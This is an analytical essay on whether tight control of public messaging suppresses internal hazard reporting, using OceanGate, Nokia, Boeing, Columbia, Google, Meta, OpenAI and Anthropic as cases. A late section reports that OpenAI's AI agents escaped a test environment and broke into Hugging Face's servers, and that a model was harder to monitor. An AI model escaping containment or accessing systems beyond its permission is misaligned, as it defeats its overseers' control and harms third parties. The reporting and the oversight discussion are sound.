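Boeing employees could report hazards through several systems but didn't know which to use when. They doubted that Speak Up, the company's preferred reporting program, would keep them anonymous, and mostly told their managers instead. The panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Some employees hesitated to report because the manager who set their pay might also investigate their report. Those who did file a report didn't always learn the outcome.

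Boeing had moved the more than 1,000 staff who carry out inspections and approvals on the FAA's behalf into a separate organization, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation against them. The panel still saw opportunities for retaliation in salary decisions and in the rankings that determine whom the company furloughs first.

The panel found that Boeing's public statements didn't match its practice, which is closer to Meyer and Rowan's decoupling than to suppression. None of these findings shows that the statements silenced anyone. Boeing's message and its reporting rules both encouraged employees to speak up, but employees had reason to doubt what would happen if they did. A lab that publishes an admirable speak-up policy could have the same problem.

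The FAA said in its September 2024 update, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and was tracking the completion of each one. Completing them would show that Boeing had changed its procedures, but finding out whether employees now trust those procedures would require another round of interviews or surveys.

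### What NASA told the Columbia investigators

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that a piece of insulating foam had struck the shuttle's left wing during launch. Engineers noticed the strike on film and asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an e-mail objecting strongly to that decision but didn't send it because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads.

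In *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board writes that NASA's first briefings described an agency in which any employee could stop an operation at the slightest sign of a problem. The board concluded that this "did not reflect reality". NASA's managers had apparently come to believe this description, or were at least willing to give it to investigators who would check it. Leaders who are sure that anyone can stop a launch may assume that silence means nobody sees a reason to stop it.

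Human Factors 101's *Space Shuttle Columbia* notes that managers also required the engineers to prove that the strike had made the shuttle unsafe, when it should have been enough that nobody could prove it safe. The engineers needed the images to meet that standard, and the managers decided whether they got them. The researcher with the one-in-five result would be in the same position if a lab demanded conclusive evidence but refused the computing time needed to collect it.

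*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes a passage in which the Board lists the accident's organizational causes, including "mischaracterization of the shuttle as operational rather than developmental". An operational vehicle is supposed to behave predictably, so a familiar fault looks like a maintenance matter, whereas the same fault in a developmental vehicle calls for an investigation. NASA described the shuttle as operational in public and also worked on that assumption internally. The Board listed this mischaracterization alongside years of tight resources, shifting priorities and schedule pressure, but did not estimate how much each contributed.

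### Messages, money and hierarchy

In each case, investigators or researchers criticized what the organization told outsiders and found reasons warnings failed. The two sets of findings were mostly separate.

| Case | Finding about messages to outsiders | Main findings about why warnings failed | Did the message contribute to silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OceanGate | Misled passengers and regulators | Firings, threats, shortage of money | Perhaps, through Rush's overconfidence |
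| Nokia | Played down competitors | Fear of superiors, pressure for quick results | Yes, by making problems seem less urgent |
| Boeing | Claimed a commitment that the evidence didn't match | Confusing channels, distrust, managers' power over pay | No such finding |
| Columbia | Called the shuttle operational and staff free to stop work | Schedule, resources, burden of proof | Possibly, by making faults seem routine |

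Only the Nokia study clearly links public statements to what employees told their superiors, and the statements were a secondary cause. The chairman's shouting had frightened people for years before Nokia had to comment on the iPhone. Managers would still have feared their bosses if Nokia had not expressed confidence in public, though some might have worried more about Apple.

OceanGate fits the common-cause view best. The company depended on customers' advance payments, which it spent on operations as soon as they arrived. It lost a $1.1 million sponsorship when the 2019 expedition fell through. Rush advanced it $1.85 million from June 2022 to May 2023, and by 2023 it was asking employees to go without pay for a while. A company that short of money has reason both to hide a crack from its customers and to get rid of an engineer who won't approve a dive. Stricter honesty toward customers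 might have ended the company sooner, but it wouldn't necessarily have made Rush more tolerant of objections.

The lack of a clear finding about public messages is only weak evidence that they had no effect. The Coast Guard was looking for the causes of an implosion and the Boeing panel was reviewing safety management, so neither set out to ask employees whether a press release or a confidentiality agreement had made them hesitate to raise concerns. Investigators of an AI accident could check whether the people who knew of the hazard also knew of the public claim it contradicted, and whether they mentioned that claim when explaining their silence to colleagues at the time.

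### Hindsight and the companies that didn't fail

Warnings look clearer after an accident than before it. Lochridge inspected the first Titan hull, which OceanGate later retired. The second hull imploded, and according to the NTSB its damage probably began in 2022, more than four years after his report. He was right that the company tested too little, but he hadn't predicted this failure. At NASA, foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights that landed safely, which is partly why managers didn't see an emergency. Judging how managers should have treated such warnings also requires knowing how many equally serious ones were not followed by an accident, and investigators seldom collect that information.

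Memories also change, and a former Nokia manager may find it more comfortable to remember being afraid than being wrong. Vuori and Huy tried to limit this problem by asking people at different levels about the same events and by looking for documents from before the collapse. Personal notes from 2005 to 2007 did mention fear. They also sent a summary of their findings to 331 former managers. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main points, but the views of the other 294 are unknown.

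An even larger problem is that accident investigations cover only companies that had accidents. Suppose 1,000 companies do dangerous work, and 800 of them control their public messages tightly. Suppose also that tight control halves a company's risk of a serious accident, from 8% to 4%. Then 32 companies with tight control and 16 with loose control would have accidents. Someone who read all 48 investigations would find tight control in two-thirds of them and might well conclude that it was dangerous. Reading more accident reports wouldn't correct the mistake, because they would still leave out the 952 companies that had no accident.

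Nokia's history illustrates the problem. The chairman people feared had been chief executive from 1992 to 2006, when the company came to dominate its industry. An investigator who visited in 2005 could have found much of the same fear in a very successful business.

Vuori and Huy also compare Nokia with Apple. They mention Apple's "famed secrecy" and suggest that its employees feared Steve Jobs in a similar way to how Nokia's feared their leaders, though less intensely. They argue that Jobs understood the technology well enough that frightened subordinates couldn't mislead him, whereas Nokia's top managers had little software expertise and depended on what they were told. An AI executive who can read the raw test results is likewise harder to mislead than one who sees only a summary slide, though this only helps with problems the executive thinks to look for.

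### Strict outside and open inside

US rules for nuclear power combine controlled public communication with open internal reporting. Emergency planning guidance tells plant operators to designate a spokesperson for the media. In a 1996 policy statement, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators that it expected a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns with their managers and the regulator without fear of retaliation. An operator can follow both, because choosing who speaks for the plant does not require limiting who may report a hazard.

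The Columbia investigators held up the US Navy's nuclear reactor program as a model for NASA. Much of the program's work is secret, yet its leaders ask for minority opinions. If nobody offers one, they consider it management's job to examine the decision more critically. This practice might have brought out objections like the one in Rocha's unsent e-mail.

These examples show that an organization can strictly control public statements without banning internal objections, but they don't show how often this combination succeeds. The 1996 statement sets out expectations and is not a binding regulation, and employees at a nuclear plant can distrust a written policy, as Boeing employees distrusted Speak Up. Choosing the Navy's program because of its good safety record also repeats the selection problem in reverse, since other secretive organizations may have encouraged dissent and still had accidents.

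The regulator also stations its own inspectors at each US nuclear plant, an outside check that AI labs mostly lack. A worker whose manager ignores a concern can take it to these technically trained inspectors, which gives managers a reason to listen even when the public will never hear about the concern. A lab that copied only the single spokesperson and the open-door policy would not put that pressure on its managers.

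Internal norms can also change after a failure. *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* (2018) describes Vuori and Huy's later study of the company's recovery. Nokia's board set new rules for conversations among its members and top managers, asked for many strategic options instead of a single plan, and pushed managers to look at data that contradicted their instincts. Vuori and Huy credit these changes with increasing trust and helping Nokia adopt a new strategy. The changes were to private conversations at the top of the company and did not depend on letting more people speak for Nokia in public.

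## Gag clauses and publication review at Google, Meta and OpenAI, 2020 to 2025

Between 2020 and 2025, Google, Meta and OpenAI each had formal rules that limited what outsiders could learn from staff about the harms of their products. Google reviewed its researchers' papers, Meta assigned lawyers to research on sensitive subjects, and OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. The evidence is strongest for Meta, because two former researchers testified under oath and gave Congress internal documents. For Google and OpenAI, it comes mostly from journalists' sources and former employees.

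### Google's review of sensitive topics

In 2020 Google added a review for "sensitive topics" to its existing checks of scientists' papers for problems such as disclosure of trade secrets. According to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the categorization of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which carries more of that reporting, also lists self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services. Android Central's *Google wanted AI researchers to 'strike a positive tone' on the company* dates the policy to June and quotes its rationale that "seemingly inoffensive projects"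 can raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Shortly before a study of recommendation systems came out, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation and political polarization. The published version said instead that such systems could promote accurate information and fairness.

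Google declined to comment. But Reuters interviewed researchers involved in the work, and someone read internal correspondence to its reporters, so the evidence that managers asked for changes is fairly strong. The changes affected what the public read, but managers had already seen the draft, so the warning had reached people inside Google who could have acted on it. The requirement to consult lawyers before starting a study is more worrying for internal reporting, because if it keeps researchers from starting one, managers don't learn what the study would have found.

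About three weeks before the Reuters story, a dispute became public over a paper co-written by Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team. The paper covered the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for doing so and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, while Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and was submitted with too little time for review. It is unclear whether the paper went through the sensitive-topics process.

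Gebru had also e-mailed an internal group for women in AI research and their allies, advising them to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference. The manager who accepted her resignation cited this e-mail as inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. The dispute was therefore partly about internal speech, but the e-mail concerned diversity and the treatment of her paper, not a newly discovered hazard. More than 2,000 Google employees then signed a public protest, so her departure didn't silence everyone, though signing a petition with thousands of colleagues is much safer than being the only person to report a bad test result.

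### DeepMind and the value of a secret

Google's later restrictions had more to do with competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Its sources were seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the details quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing the papers on the transformer, the 2017 Google design that most chatbots still use.

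The Financial Times also reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper revealing vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publication might look hostile. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company doesn't block papers about security vulnerabilities and regularly publishes them under a responsible disclosure policy. Both statements came from unnamed people, so it is hard to know how often commercial caution affects safety research. Nobody in these accounts said DeepMind had stopped researchers from telling managers about a danger.

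Researchers who can't publish may leave. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent. DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left, down from roughly 12. Anthropic's ratio in 2025 was 22 to 1, and a quarter of those who left DeepMind in the previous year went there. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. But rivals were also offering these people large sums and interesting work, and the figures don't show whether anyone had raised a concern before leaving.

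### Lawyers in Meta's research teams

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta employee, disclosed internal research on how the company's products harmed teenagers. Meta then tightened its control over such research. A letter signed by senators from both parties (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2025) describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required advance and additional review of studies on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders, bullying and child trafficking.

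Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage studied the safety of Meta's virtual reality headsets. *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), his written answers to senators, describes lawyers who reviewed sensitive research at every stage. He says they could reject a study because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the answer, remove questions from a survey, edit the report, and decide which colleagues could read it. When he objected to removing questions about psychological harm, he says, a lawyer called the demand ridiculous but said they had to comply. *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025) gives a similar account and adds that a lawyer reviewed everything Savage wrote for anyone except her manager.

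The most serious allegation concerns an interview with a family in Germany. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), the transcript of a September 2025 hearing, Sattizahn testified that a boy told the researchers that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, aged about eight or nine, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said Meta then told the team to delete its notes and recordings. Meta neither confirmed nor disputed these events, but said that any such deletion would have been to comply with privacy laws on children's data. Savage answers that the researchers were interviewing the mother, who had consented, and had not collected data from the younger child.

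Meta denies the broader charge. Its spokesperson Dani Lever said that the allegations rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that Meta had approved nearly 180 relevant studies since early 2022 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Meta also said that lawyers gave advice but never edited results, and that research leaders made the final decisions about which studies to pursue.

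The figure of 180 studies does little to settle the dispute. Sattizahn says the whistleblowers themselves conducted many of them, under the restrictions he describes. Savage points out that an approved study may never take place. Her Project Horton, a planned study of how to establish users' ages, had a budget of more than $1 million and the chief technology officer's approval before Meta canceled it. Savage says she received no explanation. Meta says research leaders dropped it because the company was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates.

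Meta very likely tightened its research rules after 2021. According to an internal document quoted in Savage's answers, a "culture of openness" now had to be balanced against the risks of conducting and sharing sensitive research. The company says the changes were meant to make research accurate and useful. Savage says her legal counterpart told her they were meant to "mitigate risk" to Meta. Six current and former researchers have supported the allegations with sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents.

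Lawsuits may not have resolved who controlled the research. CBS News reports that a New Mexico jury found thousands of violations by Meta, carrying a $375 million penalty, but the case concerned harm to children, and Meta said it would appeal. In August 2026, lawyers in a separate case brought by 29 states were still arguing over how much Sattizahn could tell the jury, according to MLex (2026). A week later, Martínez (2026) interviewed him in *Former Meta employee on company's settlement* about new safety features for teenagers following a Meta settlement.

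### How an outside leak changed inside reporting

Meta's controls affected what employees told one another. In his opening testimony, *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn says that Meta locked down internal work groups after the 2021 leak, making it nearly impossible for teams to share safety data. He told senators that he could no longer simply take a finding to colleagues working on another product. He said that other researchers who shared his concerns left, or feared for their jobs and stopped speaking up.

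*Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), her prepared testimony, says that Meta told her not to investigate the kinds of harm children were experiencing and made her feel she was risking her job if she persisted. Savage doubts she could have published her internal reports from early 2022 a year later, because scrutiny had increased so much. She told senators that Meta's most powerful weapon inside the company was "narrative". Managers described Haugen's disclosure as a leak that had hurt the researchers whose reports became public, and presented the new controls as protecting colleagues.

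Meta's case is a reason for caution about the theory of protected candor, which holds that researchers write more freely when they don't expect a leak. If the theory is right, the 2021 disclosure alone may have made some of them more guarded. But Meta's lawyers also had a reason to keep bad news out of internal documents, because a court or regulator might later read them. Legal exposure, like security, can therefore give a company grounds to limit what colleagues tell one another.

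Restrictions on research can also hide problems without making anyone more afraid to report them. Suppose a team would normally find 40 problems and report 60% of them, or 24. If lawyers reject the studies that would have uncovered half the problems, the team finds 20 and reports 12. Managers don't know about the other 28, but a survey of concerns that employees had withheld would detect only 8 of them, because nobody had found the remaining 20.

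People at Meta still objected. Sattizahn took his concerns to managers for years, and one agreed with him but told him to follow the lawyers' instructions. The chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued with researchers who criticized the restrictions in internal comments. The AFP report *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) describes repeated staff warnings that children under 13 were using the headsets. Savage got around the ban on original research by studying public reviews of Meta's apps. The evidence suggests that internal reports became fewer and weaker but did not stop.

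According to Senator Charles Grassley, Meta fired Sattizahn in 2024, six months after he raised concerns about compliance with children's privacy law. The timing would worry any colleague who knew about it, but no one testified for Meta at the hearing to explain the firing. Meta also laid off about 21,000 people in 2022 and 2023, which could have made researchers fear for their jobs regardless of the messaging rules.

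AI labs may not work the same way. When a senator asked whether the rest of the industry had this problem, Sattizahn replied that it was "pure Meta". He had worked at Sony PlayStation and alongside people from Google, and had not heard of researchers elsewhere deferring so completely to lawyers.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's non-disparagement terms applied to departing employees. In a 2024 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, describe clauses that forbade employees from ever criticizing the company. Those who did could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them from revealing that it existed.

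Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in April 2024, risking the loss of equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. Vox reported on the agreements the following month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where those agreements were mutual.

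OpenAI admitted to the clauses and withdrew them, so there is little doubt that they existed. How much its leaders knew is still disputed. A clause can discourage criticism even if a company never enforces it, since few people will risk most of their savings to test it.

The effect on internal reporting is less obvious. The non-disparagement promise didn't prohibit current employees from telling a manager about a failed test. Only employees who knew about the clause could have stayed silent because of it, and they might have hesitated to antagonize a company that could later threaten their equity. The clause could also have weakened employees' influence, because managers had less reason to fear what a dissatisfied researcher would say after leaving.

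In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew the restrictions on outside speech in its exit agreements. Even with exact numbers of internal reports from the same company before and after, it would be hard to attribute a change to the withdrawal. That month, OpenAI also released GPT-4o, two leaders of its long-term safety research resigned, the company dissolved their team, and the board set up a new safety committee.

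In a July 2024 complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected lawful disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. An unlawful restriction on contacting a regulator would be serious even if employees could speak freely to their managers, because it would remove their main alternative if those managers did nothing.

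One dispute at OpenAI did involve an internal report, a memo criticizing the company's security that the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote and shared with board members. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Aschenbrenner's account of what followed. Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI gave him a formal warning over the memo and later told him it was a major reason for firing him in April 2024. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and accused him of leaking. He says the accusation referred to a document on safety preparations that he had shared with outside researchers for feedback. The two accounts differ on whether OpenAI punished him partly for going to the board or only for the external disclosure, but colleagues who knew about both might have become more cautious either way.

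### The right to warn and its critics

In June 2024 thirteen people signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to Whistleblowers Blog, the signers included eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid risk-related criticism and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise.

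The signatories' most disputed request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. They accepted that employees should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily and should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to take their concerns to the public.

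Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that this would let safety staff disclose confidential material on their own judgment, which could be dangerous. He supported some protection for whistleblowers, but thought a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential information would have been enough. He also warned that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected the researchers to criticize a launch publicly later.

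Achiam's second objection matters more for internal reporting, because researchers can't object to plans they never hear about. Meta's reaction to Haugen's leak shows that this fear is realistic, although Meta's leaders could have fixed the problems and left research open instead. The objection is much stronger against a broad right to publish internal documents than against the letter's other requests. Ending a lifelong ban on criticism, or letting employees write anonymously to the board, doesn't require anyone to reveal a trade secret.

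Daniel Ziegler, one of the letter's organizers, said in an interview carried by Podbean that he hadn't feared speaking out internally when he worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2021. He was concerned that strong incentives now pushed companies to move ahead without enough caution. He left before ChatGPT and the commercial pressure that followed, so his experience can't show what employees felt in 2024. But it is a reason not to assume that everyone who wants stronger protection has been silenced.

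### Publication and resignation at OpenAI

Kokotajlo also told a reporter in August 2024 that there had been a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on publishing research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. This is the most direct allegation that centralized messaging affected safety research at an AI lab, but it is one former employee's account and concerns publication rather than reports to managers. He also said that safety researchers had left because they were individually "giving up", which sounds more like a sense of futility than fear.

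Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leaders on preparing for AGI, left in October 2024 for more mixed reasons. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he writes that the company reviewed its publications from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He considered some constraints reasonable and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but the constraints had become "too much" for him. He also wanted to be more independent and felt he had done much of what he set out to do.

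Brundage apparently had no difficulty expressing his views internally. He had already told executives and the board a fair amount about what OpenAI needed to do and where the gaps were. According to Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues*, he urged colleagues in his parting message to speak their minds and raise concerns inside the company. He was a senior adviser whose job was to give this advice, so a junior researcher might have found speaking up much harder. But his case shows that someone can find a company's publication rules too strict and still tell its leaders what is wrong.

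Commercial pressure was also growing. Fortune (2024) reports that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch, and that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused employees had left within months. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. These arguments are evidence of internal dissent, at least among people with access to her. The short testing period could explain both the arguments and the departures without any change in the publication rules.

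In December 2025 Wired reported a similar conflict at OpenAI over economic research, including work on how AI might affect jobs (summarized in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). Tom Cunningham, an economist who left that September, told colleagues in a farewell message that the economic research team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Wired's sources said that at least one other team member had left and that the company had become reluctant to publish unfavorable findings.

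OpenAI replied that it had expanded the economic team's scope, a reply that CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) also reports. OpenAI could widen the team's scope and still become more reluctant to publish bad news, so the reply doesn't address the main complaint. According to Wired, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff after Cunningham left that OpenAI should build solutions as well as raise problems. Some leaders evidently knew of the disagreement, but Cunningham put his criticism in a farewell message, when he no longer risked losing his job.

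### Evidence of a fall in internal reporting

All three companies restricted outside speech, but only the Meta case contains direct testimony that employees also raised fewer concerns internally.

| Case | Control over outside speech | Evidence about internal reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020 | Managers asked authors to soften papers | No evidence of a fall; managers had read the drafts and many employees protested |
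| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Scientists described delays and stricter vetting | No evidence either way |
| Meta, after 2021 | The company tightened research review; it disputes the purpose and the lawyers' role | Sworn testimony that colleagues stopped raising concerns and that teams shared less |
| OpenAI, exit agreements | The company admitted the terms and withdrew them | No evidence of a fall; Aschenbrenner says OpenAI punished a report to the board |
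| OpenAI, publication | Former staff described growing constraints | Mixed; Brundage advised the board, while Kokotajlo saw colleagues give up |

Even at Meta, control over public statements can't fully explain the fall, because the company's lawyers also controlled which studies researchers could run and who inside the company could read them. If Meta had restricted only interviews and published papers, its researchers might have continued to share their findings internally. The internal restrictions probably caused much of the fall, though fear of outside exposure seems to have prompted them.

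The evidence on all three companies also comes disproportionately from people whose concerns went unanswered. A researcher who raised a serious problem and saw it fixed quickly had little reason to contact a reporter or a senator.

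## Open dissent and dismissals at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Most of the people who criticized Google, Meta and OpenAI in the earlier cases had already left the companies. But in July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public warning about the technology they were building. About two months later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who say the company punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside experts. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information.

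### A letter that executives also signed

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures when it came out on July 28, 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It warns that once AI automates AI research, progress may become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Because competition discourages any single company from slowing down, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced work, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

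Only 13 people had signed the 2024 letter asking for a right to warn. Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI researcher who objected to that letter, signed this one, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. So many employees probably would not have signed if they were too frightened to mention the dangers of AI.

The letter is much weaker evidence that employees can disagree with their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies then endorsed it. An employee who signed was agreeing with senior managers, and the letter contains no accusations against any company. Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, thinks it is deliberately vague about how bad the danger is because fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded version.

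Some signers went further in personal comments. Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers didn't intend, wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". This was a stronger public position than that of OpenAI, which said in its endorsement only that the world might need to control the pace "at some point in the future". But Carroll's comment was about a danger the whole industry creates, so it didn't embarrass any particular manager.

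Mowshowitz also quotes a count of signatures by company from the evening of July 28, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These signing rates don't reliably show which lab's employees feel freer to speak, because an employee who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter or not yet heard of it. Anthropic's staff could also see their chief executive's name on the list. By October the number of signers at OpenAI had risen to 394, which would be 3.8% of the same headcount.

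### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had worked there for four months and gave up his equity when he left, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that he also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead without acting responsibly.

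Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions), replied publicly that Coxon was "correct" and wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Another current employee, Samuel Marks, said human extinction could happen within a few years.

Coxon had made two claims, one about what AI developers believe and one about how their companies behave. Hubinger and Marks clearly supported the first. The word "correct" may also have covered the second, which would mean that a senior employee had publicly accused his own employer of irresponsibility. But the rest of what he wrote is about the danger, not Anthropic's conduct.

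Solender quotes no reply from Anthropic to the resignation. That month, Amodei published an essay about pacing AI development, which was in keeping with the warning. On X, Hubinger quoted the essay's warning that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI, which Coxon had also accused, said the day after his post that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. None of these statements addresses the charge that the two companies were acting irresponsibly in the meantime.

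Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, had left Anthropic the same way before Coxon. He resigned in February with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four prominent departures from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI within about a week. It is unclear how much, if anything, Sharma or Coxon had told managers about their concerns before resigning.

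### Alarm from the top

An Anthropic employee who says publicly that AI might end humanity is saying something close to what the chief executive says. None of the unspoken beliefs that Detert and Edmondson identified would discourage this, because it does not embarrass a boss or contradict an approved statement. Hubinger's frankness is therefore a poor test of whether Anthropic's staff can report unwelcome facts about the company.

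The researcher with the one-in-five result would be in a different position. A lab's leaders can tell the public both that AI is extremely dangerous and that their safeguards against cyberattacks are reliable. The test result is consistent with the first claim but contradicts the second. It might even be harder to raise at a company known for taking danger seriously, because that reputation helps sell its products.

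When leaders voice alarm, employees can quote them in internal disputes. In his second essay on pacing, published in November, Amodei proposes a law that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A manager at Anthropic who told a researcher not to talk to an evaluator would have to explain why the company was advocating the opposite. This gives the researcher some leverage, although the proposal concerns evaluators and might not help much with a disputed test result.

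OpenAI's leaders have voiced alarm too, so the company doesn't provide a clean contrast. The day after the July letter appeared, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI differed in that by October several former employees were publicly disputing the company's account of its own conduct, and its leaders could not simply agree with those critics.

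Earlier, in February, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to KFGO, a US radio station. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Because she had objected internally to a product decision, her case is more relevant to internal dissent than any resignation letter. But outsiders can't determine whether she was fired for her opposition or for the alleged discrimination, and colleagues who had to guess might have drawn different lessons.

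### Three researchers leave OpenAI

The October dismissals followed a security incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A group of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI let two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, published a detailed report in late August.

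On September 1, The Information reported concerns that OpenAI's Astra model was harder to monitor. On September 12, Altman promised that OpenAI would expand outside evaluators' access, as Anthropic had done.

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The Journal did not name them at first but later identified them using anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough. She also coined the term "pacing," which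 the July letter popularized.

In its first statement, OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to the company, an unnamed research leader sent staff a memo on October 7. The leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The researchers published their recommendations the next day, so OpenAI must have received them before publication.

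Korbak, Wang and Balesni made their recommendations in a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, posted on October 8 and addressed to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, and set out clearly how employees may work with those experts.

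On October 9, OpenAI replied on X that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also repeated its commitment to outside evaluators.

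### What each side says happened

The researchers' letter answers several accusations, including some that they had apparently heard only as rumors.

| Issue | The researchers' account | OpenAI's public account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with METR | OpenAI told him verbally that this was the reason. Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies as they then stood | It has not described any improper communication |
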